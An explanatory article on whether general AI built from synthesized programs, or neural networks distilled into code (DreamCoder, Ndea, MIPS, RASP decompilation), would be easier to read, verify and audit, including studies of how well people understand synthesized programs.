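# Safety and interpretability of general AI built from synthesized programs

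## What program-based general AI is and what is claimed for its safety

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples or a specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must and must not do. The technique is almost as old as AI research. Its best-known products are modest, such as the Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after a user edits a cell or two. But some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to master new kinds of problems about as well as a person can, will come from a system that searches for explicit programs, saves the useful ones and builds new ones out of them.

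A program-based general AI would keep much of its knowledge as source code. A neural network keeps its knowledge as weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read rules directly from them. The safety argument for program-based AI starts from this difference, because people have decades of practice at reading code, proving things about it and running it with restricted permissions, but have no equally dependable methods for weights.

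### How the search works

Take a language with four operations on lists of numbers: *reverse* the list, *sort* it in ascending order, *double* every number, and *drop* the first number. A program is a sequence of these operations. A user gives two examples of the function they want: [2, 1] should become [2, 4], and [3, 1, 2] should become [2, 4, 6].

The search tries the four one-step programs and none works. There are sixteen two-step programs, and four of them turn [2, 1] into [2, 4]. "Reverse, then double" is one of the four, but it turns [3, 1, 2] into [4, 2, 6], which is wrong. "Sort, then double" passes on both lists, as does "double, then sort", which always gives the same result. The search returns whichever it reaches first. If the user had supplied only [2, 1], the search could have returned the reversing program, and it would have passed the available check.

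This is a toy case of a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task and so narrow the search. Narrowing the search matters because the number of candidate programs multiplies with every step. Four operations allow about a million programs of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Twenty operations allow about ten trillion programs of ten steps. Practical languages also have variables, conditions and functions inside functions, so the number grows even faster. Researchers call this growth combinatorial explosion, and the AI researcher François Chollet blames it in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* for confining program synthesis to very short programs.

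*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) remains the clearest example of how to make program search easier. Its rule of thumb is that the difficulty of a search is roughly breadth<sup>depth</sup>, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. DreamCoder reduces breadth with a guidance network, a neural network that proposes programs or ranks which ones the search tries first. It reduces depth with library learning, which saves recurring pieces of solved programs as new named operations. This increases breadth a little, because each new operation adds another choice.

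The system runs in a loop. It takes a batch of tasks, tries candidate programs in the order the network ranks them, and runs each one against the task's examples. It keeps up to five successful programs per task, preferring those that are short in the current language. Then it searches its solutions for shared fragments and adds to the library the ones that compress the solutions most. Finally, it retrains the network on solved tasks and on invented ones, and starts again with a richer language and a network that ranks programs better.

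Reusing learned functions can make a program shorter and much faster to find. DreamCoder started with basic list operations and learned, in turn, to filter a list, find its maximum, find its *n*th largest element and sort it. The sorting program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. When Ellis and colleagues wrote the same program using only the starting operations, it had 32 calls, and brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems (such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T."), the system solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% after.

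These domains are small, though. DreamCoder typically trained on one or two hundred tasks from a single domain, for about a day on 20 to 100 processors. When it started with only a minimal subset of the 1959 language Lisp instead of its usual built-in operations, it needed about five days to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

### Chollet's proposal and his company

Chollet makes the best-known case for scaling this up to general intelligence. He created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

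Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare two ways of learning. Deep learning needs a great deal of data and fits a function with adjustable numbers by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. Program synthesis searches for a way to combine operations from a domain-specific language (DSL). It can work from a handful of examples, but the computation required grows explosively. Chollet argues that each method can make up for the other's weakness. He compares this to chess, where a player calculates step by step but only for the few moves that intuition picks out.

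François Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet*, that the "outer structure" of the future system would be discrete program search. Neural networks would suggest the next step and judge whether a half-built program was worth continuing. The system would assemble its programs from a bank of modules. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a version in which this bank keeps growing as the system solves more problems.

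Some of those modules would be neural networks, because Chollet does not propose to write perception as code. He writes in his textbook that a hand-coded program for recognising handwritten digits might reach 90% accuracy after thousands of lines, while a small network does better with less effort. Even the system planned by the approach's leading advocate would therefore contain parts that nobody can read as a program, which matters a good deal for safety.

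Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced a laboratory called Ndea in January 2025 to pursue the idea. Chollet gave it "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea's homepage described program synthesis and deep learning as "equally important". Ndea made a bolder claim in April 2026, when it quoted Chollet as saying that it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", called "Symbolic Descent".

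It is hard to tell exactly what symbolic descent involves. The topic list for Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), the podcast episode that quotation comes from, includes replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs. Summify's *François Chollet*, a weak source because it is a machine-made summary of the episode, describes a search for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, which does the job gradient descent does for neural networks. It also reports that Chollet puts the chance of success at 10 to 15% and suggests that the core of an AGI might fit in under 10,000 lines of code. A small team can read that much code, which would help an audit. But the code would operate on a large knowledge base that isn't included in the line count, and much of the system's behaviour could come from the knowledge base.

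These descriptions give an aim but no algorithm. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs Ndea, lists a team of 15 in its company profile, *Ndea*. Ndea's posts from January to June 2026 advertise podcast interviews and a job in search guidance, but announce no working system.

### What exists today

No general AI of this kind exists. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are neural networks that write programs, and results on Chollet's own benchmarks show how this came about. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC-AGI by having the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and testing each program on the worked examples. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, and concluded that no existing frontier approach could do it. Two months later OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at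 length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet's textbook calls this a breakthrough and groups o3 with methods that search or learn during the test itself, which is consistent with part of his thesis. But he had also said that an explicit program-search engine would run outside the model, and o3 had none.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a program searcher with no neural network. It scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of the next version, ARC-AGI-2. Confluence Labs, a start-up that has language models write the programs, reports 97.9% on the public evaluation. AlexNot is several hundred thousand times cheaper per puzzle ($0.000035 against $11.77), so pure search has an advantage in cost but not yet in breadth of ability.

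ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of them and that frontier models scored below 1% in March. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system named Tycho at 100% on the public demonstration games. Tycho is a neural model that can request an executable model of a game's rules, have it tested against what has happened so far, and plan with it. The programs contribute substantially to how Tycho plays, but they are tools, and the neural model determines when they are used.

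*ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to turn a small set of language models' reasoning traces into symbolic solvers, because the models are unreliable on problems that need a large combinatorial search. A more radical proposal, distillation into code, is to replace a trained neural network with an ordinary program that does the same task. Nobody has a complete program-based general AI to test, so evidence about its safety has to come from parts of the proposed system and from related systems.

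### Four claims

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's approach as "100% interpretable and verifiable". Interpretability and verifiability are separate properties, and a full safety case needs two more. A system can have one of these four properties without the others.

A system is readable if a person can work out from its code what it will do and why. Anyone who reads "sort, then double" can predict that [9, 4] will become [8, 18]. Ellis and colleagues claim this kind of readability for DreamCoder's sorting program, which they say reads naturally as "get the *n*th largest number" for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They call the 32-call version of the same program cryptic. Readability evidently depends on the vocabulary a program is written in as much as on its being code.

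Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets its specification on every allowed input. For the sorting program, a proof would cover every possible list, not just the two in the examples above. A proof checker, a small program that confirms each step of a proof, lets people accept the result without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. The program doesn't need to be readable either. DreamCoder's short and long sorting programs compute the same function, so a theorem about the outputs of one also holds for the other. However, proofs are hard to produce. Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) reports that language models still struggle with programming languages that support verification, largely because people have written so few verified programs for them to learn from.

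An audit covers both the final program and how the system arrived at it, including which examples it had, which candidates the search rejected, which version of the library it used, and what the network recommended. The search software can log all of this, which is an advantage, but the log does not show why the network ranked one candidate above another.

Constraint concerns what a program can do. The four-operation language has no way to delete a file or send a message, so no program the search finds can do either. Nobody has to read the program or prove anything about it to know this. Constraint is the most attractive of the four claims, but also the hardest to maintain for a general AI, since a useful one will need operations that act on the world.

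### Where opacity and error can sit

Moving knowledge from weights into code does not remove the places where something can go wrong unseen. There are at least five.

- **The program** may be too long or too tangled to follow, like the 32-call sort.
- **The library** can hide the tangle. A five-call program is only as clear as the operations it calls, and those call others; DreamCoder's *n*th-largest routine sits four layers deep. An error in one entry also reaches every program that uses it.
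- **The guidance network** is still a neural network. It cannot make a wrong program pass a test, but where several programs pass, its ranking largely settles which one the user gets. With [2, 1] as the only example, that would have been the choice between sorting and reversing.
- **The specification** may fail to say what people meant. If it asked only for a list in ascending order, "sort" alone would satisfy it and the doubling would be lost. Ndea's own podcast treats this as a live problem: Audible's *February 2026 Podcast Recap* (2026) lists "Why 'correct' programs still behave badly" among the themes of its first eight conversations.
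- **The trusted base** is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything, such as the proof checker, the compiler that translates the code for the machine, the runtime that executes it, and the hardware.

A neural network could also end up in the trusted base. Macfarlane, Bonnet (who works at Ndea) and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* that DSLs take a lot of labour to design and may not carry over to new domains. Their title names an alternative, a language that a neural network interprets. A program in such a language could be short and tidy while the meaning of every operation in it was stored in the interpreter's weights.

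## Turning a trained neural network into a program

Unlike program search, which starts from a language and a set of examples, distillation into code starts from a trained neural network, which is often much easier to get. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes distilling powerful AI into code before anyone deploys it.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks owe their success to their ability to learn, rather than to any advantage in running the finished computation. A small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, so gradient descent can reduce the error step by step. This does not work on Python programs, because changing one character usually breaks them. Once trained, a network is just one way to carry out a computation, and the two expect that ordinary software could do the same job with no loss of performance. That holds only if the computation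 can be written as a reasonably compact program.

There are two proposed ways to turn a trained network into code. The network can write out what it has learned as a program, much as a scientist turns an intuition about falling objects into an equation. Or a second AI system with full access to the network's weights can extract the algorithm from them. The second approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

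When a model writes code to solve a task, the code may use a different method from the one in the model's own weights. This hardly matters if the code will replace the model, because people can test the code directly. But if the model stays in use, code that uses a different method is a poor guide to how the model works. Extracting the program from the weights avoids this problem in principle but is much harder.

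### How MIPS works

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) is the clearest demonstration of extracting code from a neural network's weights. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which is designed to turn examples into Python code without human help.

MIPS first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step *i* the network computes a new hidden state h<sub>i</sub> = f(h<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) from the old one and the current input, then an output y<sub>i</sub> = g(h<sub>i</sub>). Both f and g are small neural networks. MIPS tries different sizes and looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes on a test batch of 65,536 examples, because a smaller network leaves less to decode.

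Next, MIPS rewrites the weights in a standard form and rounds any within 0.01 of a whole number. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and which one a network ends up with depends on its random starting values. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, the program produced without this step had variables that started at values such as 198 and −11 and changed by rules like "−b + c + 190". With this step, the five variables held the last five numbers, and the program added them.

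MIPS then runs the network on its training examples and collects the hidden states, which are continuous but tend to cluster on simple tasks. Four tight clusters could represent two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program. On other tasks the states form a grid, and MIPS works out its spacing. For example, it can replace the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 with the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each value is 1.5 times its whole number, plus 0.2.

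The network is now a finite state machine, a device with a fixed set of states and tables of rules for moving between them. MIPS must then find short formulas that reproduce the tables. For bits, it looks for a Boolean formula, built from operations such as "and" and "or". For integers, it first tries a linear formula and then searches through more complicated ones. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop and prints the program.

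Binary addition shows what comes out. The network reads two binary numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time, and its hidden states form four clusters. One of the two bits they encode is the digit to output and the other is the carry. The program that MIPS extracted adds the carry to the two incoming digits. It outputs 1 if the total is odd and carries 1 if the total is more than one. To add 11 and 01 (three and one), it goes through these steps:

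| Step | Digits read | Carry in | Total | Digit out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output digits, written from right to left, are 100, which is four in binary. Nobody had given the network this method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder. Children learn the decimal version at school. Michaud and colleagues then proved that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing alone could not establish.

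### What MIPS could not extract

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and both failed on 19. Michaud and colleagues present this as evidence that the methods complement each other. The scores are a poor guide to which method is better, because GPT-4 Turbo saw one list of ten inputs with the matching outputs and had three attempts, whereas each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples at a time. GPT-4 Turbo was also OpenAI's latest model as of January 2024, and language models have become far better at writing programs since.

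The 30 failures are more informative than the comparison. Michaud and colleagues excluded any task that the network could not learn perfectly, so in all 30 cases MIPS failed to produce a correct program from a network that did the task without error. MIPS was also inconsistent across similar tasks. It extracted addition in base two but not in bases three to seven, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

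Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. In some networks the hidden states were nearly discrete but too noisy, so a few entries in the lookup table were wrong and no short formula fitted the whole table. A person could often see the intended rule in such a table. Other networks, for instance those that found the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities instead of working as finite state machines, so there were no clusters for MIPS to label.

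### From recurrent networks to transformers

Today's language models are transformers, not recurrent networks of this kind. A transformer processes a sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, followed by a small network that transforms the result at each position. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language based on these operations. A RASP program selects positions, combines the information there and applies functions to it. RASP is useful here because each line corresponds to something a transformer can do.

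The compiler Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen worked in the other direction in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which are transformers that people can convert to code after training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the method limits training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. The variables must therefore take values from a fixed set of categories, and each attention head must pick out a single position instead of blending several.

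*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to continuous numbers with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer. Its attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each of its arithmetic units normally takes just two inputs. Early in training, the choices of position and inputs are weighted mixtures of the options, and they gradually become discrete. A program then tests whether each head follows a recognisable pattern, such as "look one step back", and fits a formula to each arithmetic unit.

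The extracted Python was perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. It scored 0.99 on binary addition, compared with 1.00 for MIPS, and only 0.02 on the motion of a particle in a magnetic field. It also reproduced five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, that MIPS cannot handle. The restrictions that make extraction possible also limit what the network can compute, and Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks would need more layers as the input gets longer. The Discrete Transformer can therefore help people build a more readable system, but not read an existing network.

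*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first translates small transformers, trained in the usual way, into complete programs. Each path that information can take through a transformer's heads and layers gets its own variable. The resulting program reproduces the network exactly, provided that layer normalisation, a rescaling step, can be replaced by a simpler linear one. For one network with four layers of four heads each, the program was 16,201,616 lines long.

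A 16-million-line program is too long to read, so the second stage removes whatever the network can do without. The software cuts parts of the program, checks whether the answers change, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "is equal to" where it can. This shrank the program, which finds the most frequent character in a string, to three lines that count the characters and choose the one with the highest count. A one-layer network trained on the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three-line program.

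Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The two must match at every position that counts towards training, so one wrong character makes the whole input a mismatch. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 50 items and compared them with the programs on sequences of up to 150. By this standard they decompiled networks for 17 of 28 tasks, which included sorting, copying and checking nested brackets.

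### Do networks contain compact programs?

MIPS and the RASP results lend some support to the idea that deep learning is itself a form of program synthesis. On this view, training searches for an algorithm much as DreamCoder does, except that gradient descent guides the search and the weights store the result. Extracting a program from the network would then be like recovering source code from a compiled program.

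The strongest evidence comes from which networks Huang and colleagues could decompile. On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, a network kept working on sequences longer than any it had trained on, and the researchers could decompile a network for each of those eight tasks but for none of the other three. On a second group of tasks, which required recognising which symbols may come next in a formal language, they decompiled nine of the fourteen networks that generalised and none of the three that did not. This is what one would expect if networks that generalise have found a short rule and the others rely on something messier.

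Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points to find the most frequent character, and all ten yielded the same program. Of ten networks trained to copy a string without repeated symbols, seven could be decompiled, and they yielded three different programs. Only one of the ten networks trained on a counting task could be decompiled.

But a network can perform well without containing any short program that these methods can find. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect on sequences of the lengths they had trained on (the worst scored 99.4%) but poor on long ones. For three of the six, they could not find a program that matched the network even on the shorter lengths. This is a problem for a safety case because the networks hardest to convert may also be the ones most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

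A network's architecture also affects which algorithm can be extracted from it. MIPS succeeded on binary addition, but the best small transformer that Huang and colleagues trained on the task got only half the answers right at familiar lengths and none at the longest ones, so its weights contained no correct addition algorithm to extract. Zhang and colleagues changed the algorithm their network learned by removing its arithmetic units. The network normally found the larger of two numbers by arithmetic, but without those units it learned to point to the larger number and copy it.

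The choice of tasks favours the optimistic view, because sorting, copying and addition all have short programs that people already knew. The experiments show that networks can find such programs when they exist, but not that translation, conversation or medical diagnosis has one. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search directly for programs without using a network. The programs are written in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, and the search makes random edits and mostly keeps the ones that help. Within 300 seconds it found programs that classified every training and test string correctly for 13 of 18 formal languages. For tasks this small, a network may be unnecessary. The case for extraction depends on tasks that networks can learn but direct search cannot solve, and the evidence is weakest for those tasks.

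Line counts also understate the size of these programs. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted has only a few lines, but one of them contains a learned table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, which makes 22,500 entries. A person can see this table's regular pattern in a plot, but a less regular table could leave most of the network's behaviour in a single line that is hard to understand.

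### Programs inside real language models

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to explain parts of much larger networks. They recorded which words each attention head in four language models attended to as the model processed short children's stories. They gave a summary of the strongest patterns to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python program to predict each head's pattern from the text alone. A typical program might predict attention mainly to the first word, or between grammatically related words. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads cost about $150.

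Each program's score is its overlap with the real attention pattern. Every pair of words has a real weight and a predicted weight, and the overlap is the sum of the smaller weights from each pair divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 67%. The average best score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

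Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' original attention patterns with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. They could replace 30 to 40% of the heads without lowering the models' scores much on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

It is easy to read too much into these figures, because the programs replace only a small part of the model. They determine which tokens a head attends to, while the original weights still determine what information it takes from those tokens and what later layers do with it. Many of the heads that are easiest to replace also have very little effect. In GPT-2, deleting heads gave nearly the same test scores as replacing them with programs, until about half were gone. In TinyLlama, the two were nearly indistinguishable up to about a third. The programs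 do help beyond those points, and substituting the wrong type of program raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5 to 10% of heads. Even so, Hayes and colleagues have translated only part of the attention mechanism, and the rest of the model is still neural.

### Measuring what the program leaves out

How closely the program needs to match the network depends on whether it replaces the network or only explains it. If it replaces the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, anything the program leaves out is gone, whether a hidden fault or a useful ability. If the network stays in use, anything the program leaves out can still affect the world. A program that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs could be a decent replacement for some purposes, but it wouldn't explain what the network does on the other 10%.

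The obvious way to test the program is to run it and the network on the same inputs and count disagreements. The comparison should use the network's actual answers, including its mistakes, because a program that always adds correctly does not faithfully describe a network that sometimes adds incorrectly. The sample also has to cover unusual inputs. If one input in a million triggers a particular behaviour, a random test of 65,536 inputs will miss it about 94% of the time. For very small tasks, a computer can try every input. Two ten-digit binary numbers, for example, have only about a million combinations.

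Average performance can also hide damage to a specific ability. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a small circuit, used in a task involving quotation marks, from a model of GPT-2's size. The damaged model would have passed a test of overall quality, because its general text prediction stayed within the limit set beforehand, but its agreement with the original model on the quotation task fell to 94%.

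Even on the right task, matching outputs does not show that a program is right. In the same experiment, researchers replaced two attention heads with programs and trained the rest of the model further until its behaviour on the task matched exactly. When they deleted both programs, the model still made the same decisions. The extra training had evidently made the programs unnecessary by changing other weights, so the exact match was no evidence that the programs were right. A fair test has to compare using the program with deleting the part it replaces, and prevent the rest of the network from compensating.

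Researchers would also like to check an extracted program against a known correct one, but Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct account of a real transformer's internal wiring. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, they test their methods on networks built from known RASP programs and then retrained to look more like ordinary ones. They can compare their results with the original programs, but success on such networks may not carry over to language models, which nobody designed around a program.

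Two programs can be compared more rigorously than a program and a network. Jiang and colleagues use a verification tool that can prove two C-RASP programs accept exactly the same strings, or find a string on which they differ. With it, they found and confirmed a simpler equivalent program for 15 of their 18 languages within the time limit. So people may be able to prove that a simplified program matches the extracted one, while having only evidence from a sample of inputs that the extracted program matches the network.

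### Does the extractable share grow with intelligence?

Tegmark conjectures that the extractable share of a system's knowledge grows with its intelligence. If so, incomplete extraction would become less of a problem as AI improves. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly observe that humans are the only species able to express much of their own knowledge in symbols. But they warn that a model may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can convert all its knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late to use the method for safety.

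The rise from 69 to 79% in Hayes and colleagues' scores is only weak support, because it comes from three models of different designs and size is only loosely related to intelligence. Hayes and colleagues suggest that when a model has more attention heads, each head can have a narrower function, which a short program can describe. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that more programs were written for the two larger models (704 and 672, against 144 for GPT-2), and each head's score comes from the best match among all the programs written for its model. The scores also cover only attention patterns, not the rest of the model, where much of its knowledge may be.

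Progress in writing code is stronger evidence that the absolute amount grows. The ARC-AGI results since 2024 show that better models can express more solutions as programs. But each program solves one puzzle, and the ability to come up with a program for a new puzzle stays in the weights. That is the ability a program-based general AI would most need in readable form.

The share of a model's knowledge that has been extracted could fall even as the amount rises, because a more capable model also contains more knowledge that nobody has extracted. A proper test would convert models of increasing ability from one family into code as fully as possible, then run the code on a broad set of tasks with the models switched off. If the conjecture is right, the code from more capable models would retain a larger fraction of the original model's performance. None of these experiments measures that fraction,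 so the conjecture remains a guess.

### Why algorithms are easier to extract than perception or knowledge

An algorithm such as addition uses a few variables and repeats the same step however long the input is, so a dozen lines of Python cover infinitely many cases. The extraction software also has a clear target, because the carry in addition is either 0 or 1 and the hidden states that encode it should fall into two groups.

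Perception has no such natural units. A handwritten 4 differs from a 9 through many small variations in shape, with a continuous range of images between them. Chollet's example of digit recognition suggests that a program for this would be unwieldy. MIPS already failed when networks used continuous quantities to find the most common number in a list. The Discrete Transformer handles some continuous tasks, such as free fall and a damped spring, but these have short equations already known from physics.

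Broad knowledge is also hard to turn into a short program. Code that contains the world's capital cities, for example, must store them one by one, because no rule shorter than the list will produce them. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could become a simple RASP program, given how varied its training data are, but they think it may contain small programs for particular jobs. One candidate is the induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. Other researchers have found it in real language models, and it works the same way as the string-copying program that Huang and colleagues extracted.

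Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about the proposal, suggested a way round this. He expects that most of the parameters in a large language model store facts, and that people could move these facts into a database, leaving a much smaller set of algorithms to prove things about. An auditor could then look up, correct or delete a single fact. But much of a language model's knowledge is harder to separate into entries, such as how likely a rumour is to be true, or which of a patient's symptoms to take seriously. These judgements combine many weak clues, and nobody has yet shown that they can be cleanly divided into a table of facts and a short program for using them.

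## Judging whether people can read the programs

After a search finds a program or researchers extract one from a network, an auditor still has to find out whether people can read it. A good test is to give the program to people who have never seen it and measure what they can do with it. Researchers often just print a program that looks clear, as Ellis and colleagues did with DreamCoder's sorting routine, but this is weak evidence because they choose the example and already know what it does.

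### Three tests of legibility

The easiest test, which researchers call simulatability, is whether a person can predict the program's output for a new input. A patient reader can work through almost any short program by hand, so passing is weak evidence of understanding. One program that MIPS extracted added the last five numbers in a list with rules like "−b + c + 190". Anyone could follow those rules to the right total without noticing that they were adding five numbers.

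In a harder test, researchers change a working program slightly, for example by making a loop stop one step early, and ask people to find the change. This resembles an auditor's work, but people can only recognise a fault if they know what the program is for. A random fault is also probably easier to find than one hidden on purpose.

The most demanding test is to ask readers why the program works. A reader who can explain what each part contributes can predict what the program will do on kinds of input nobody has tried, and what would break if a line changed. Safety depends mostly on this ability, because auditors may not have thought to run the dangerous cases.

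### What people could do with the programs

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how the AI pioneer Donald Michie distinguished "strong" from "ultra-strong" machine learning in 1988. A strong learner writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner does this in a form that makes people better at the task than they would have become on their own. Any program synthesizer is a strong learner, but only a test on people can show that it is ultra-strong.

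Stephen Muggleton and colleagues ran the first successful test in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of program synthesis that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Participants could not reliably work out a concept from the examples alone, but after reading the definition the system had learned, they could apply it to new cases. This is good evidence that people can use a synthesized program, at least when it is a short definition.

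In a later trial, explanations of learned programs did not clearly help people learn to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*). The best strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the number of places where the fault could be. An inductive logic programming system learned logic programs for this strategy, and language models explained them in English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well on circuits and on two related problems.

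Ai and colleagues then looked separately at people who had done well on their first attempt. In this group, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation, while the models' explanations made no difference. This was an exploratory analysis of 56 people, so it needs repeating. Ai and colleagues think the models' explanations were too long for the difficulty of the task. That fits a conjecture in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) that a machine-learned program can make people's understanding worse if learning it takes more working memory than they have.

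The best recent evidence from tests with planted faults concerns code written by language models. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and produced another with a language model. The researchers then planted faults, such as reversed conditions and numbers that were off by one, in both pieces. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

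This gap is modest, but each task involved only one method, a short block of code that does one job. The participants had also at least written the prompts. An auditor of a synthesized program has neither written nor requested it, so they start out knowing less about it.

Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues that comes closer to testing whether people understand why a program works. In it, 54 students built a website and answered questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Those who built it with a coding agent did substantially worse on the questions than those who used a chatbot.

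Decision trees, which choose an action through a series of if-then questions, are a popular replacement for neural networks that play games or control machines. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees to the choices of game-playing networks and asked people to use a tree to predict the player's next move. But the tree for a game like Ms Pac-Man receives 16 numbers that a neural network has computed from the screen, rather than the positions of the ghosts. A person can therefore predict the move correctly by following the branches, without knowing what any of those numbers stands for.

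Trees extracted from networks also often remain too large for people to understand reliably, according to *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026). Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use substitute measures, such as the running time and memory use proposed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). These may indicate how much work it takes to trace a decision by hand, but a short but confusing program would score well on both.

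### Why synthesized code is hard to read

A search usually scores a program by its outputs and perhaps its length. Neither score measures clarity, so the program it finds can be unreadable in several ways.

Genetic programming tends to produce programs that are too long, a problem called bloat. It keeps a population of programs, copies the ones that score best, and makes random changes to the copies or swaps pieces between them. In the four-operation list language, "reverse, reverse, sort, double" gives the same results as "sort, double". The two extra steps don't lower the score, so selecting for high scores doesn't remove them. They may even help the program survive, because a random change is more likely to hit a step that doesn't matter. The reader has to work out which steps are useless, and this can be difficult when there are hundreds of them.

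Software can remove some of the bloat afterwards. Jiang and colleagues' tool for C-RASP programs can prove that a shorter version behaves the same as the original. Ringer and Tokic use a looser test for decision trees. They simplify the tree, run it again, and keep the change if performance is not meaningfully worse. This can delete a branch that matters only in a rare situation, so the pruned tree needs its own safety check.

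A search that strongly prefers short programs can cause the opposite problem. *LILO*, a successor to DreamCoder, saved the following routine for replacing one piece of text with another:

`(λ (λ (λ (flatten (map (λ (if (match $1 $0) $2 $0)) (split empty_string $2))))))`

The routine splits a text into characters, replaces the ones that match a pattern, and joins everything again. It is correct and fits on one line, but the variables have numbers instead of names, and each number depends on how deeply the variable is nested. The first `$2` is the replacement and the second is the whole text, but the line has no labels to show this.

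The routine had no meaningful name either. The software named it `fn_43`, and other routines used it under that name, so anyone reading them had to look up what it did.

### Automatic names and documentation

Language models can supply the missing names. *LILO* (Grand, Wong et al., 2023) introduced a step called AutoDoc, which prompts a model to name and describe each saved routine, given examples of its use. It renamed a routine that matches vowels from `fn_42` to `vowel_regex`. The model could then use that name to interpret and describe other routines, such as one that replaces consonants.

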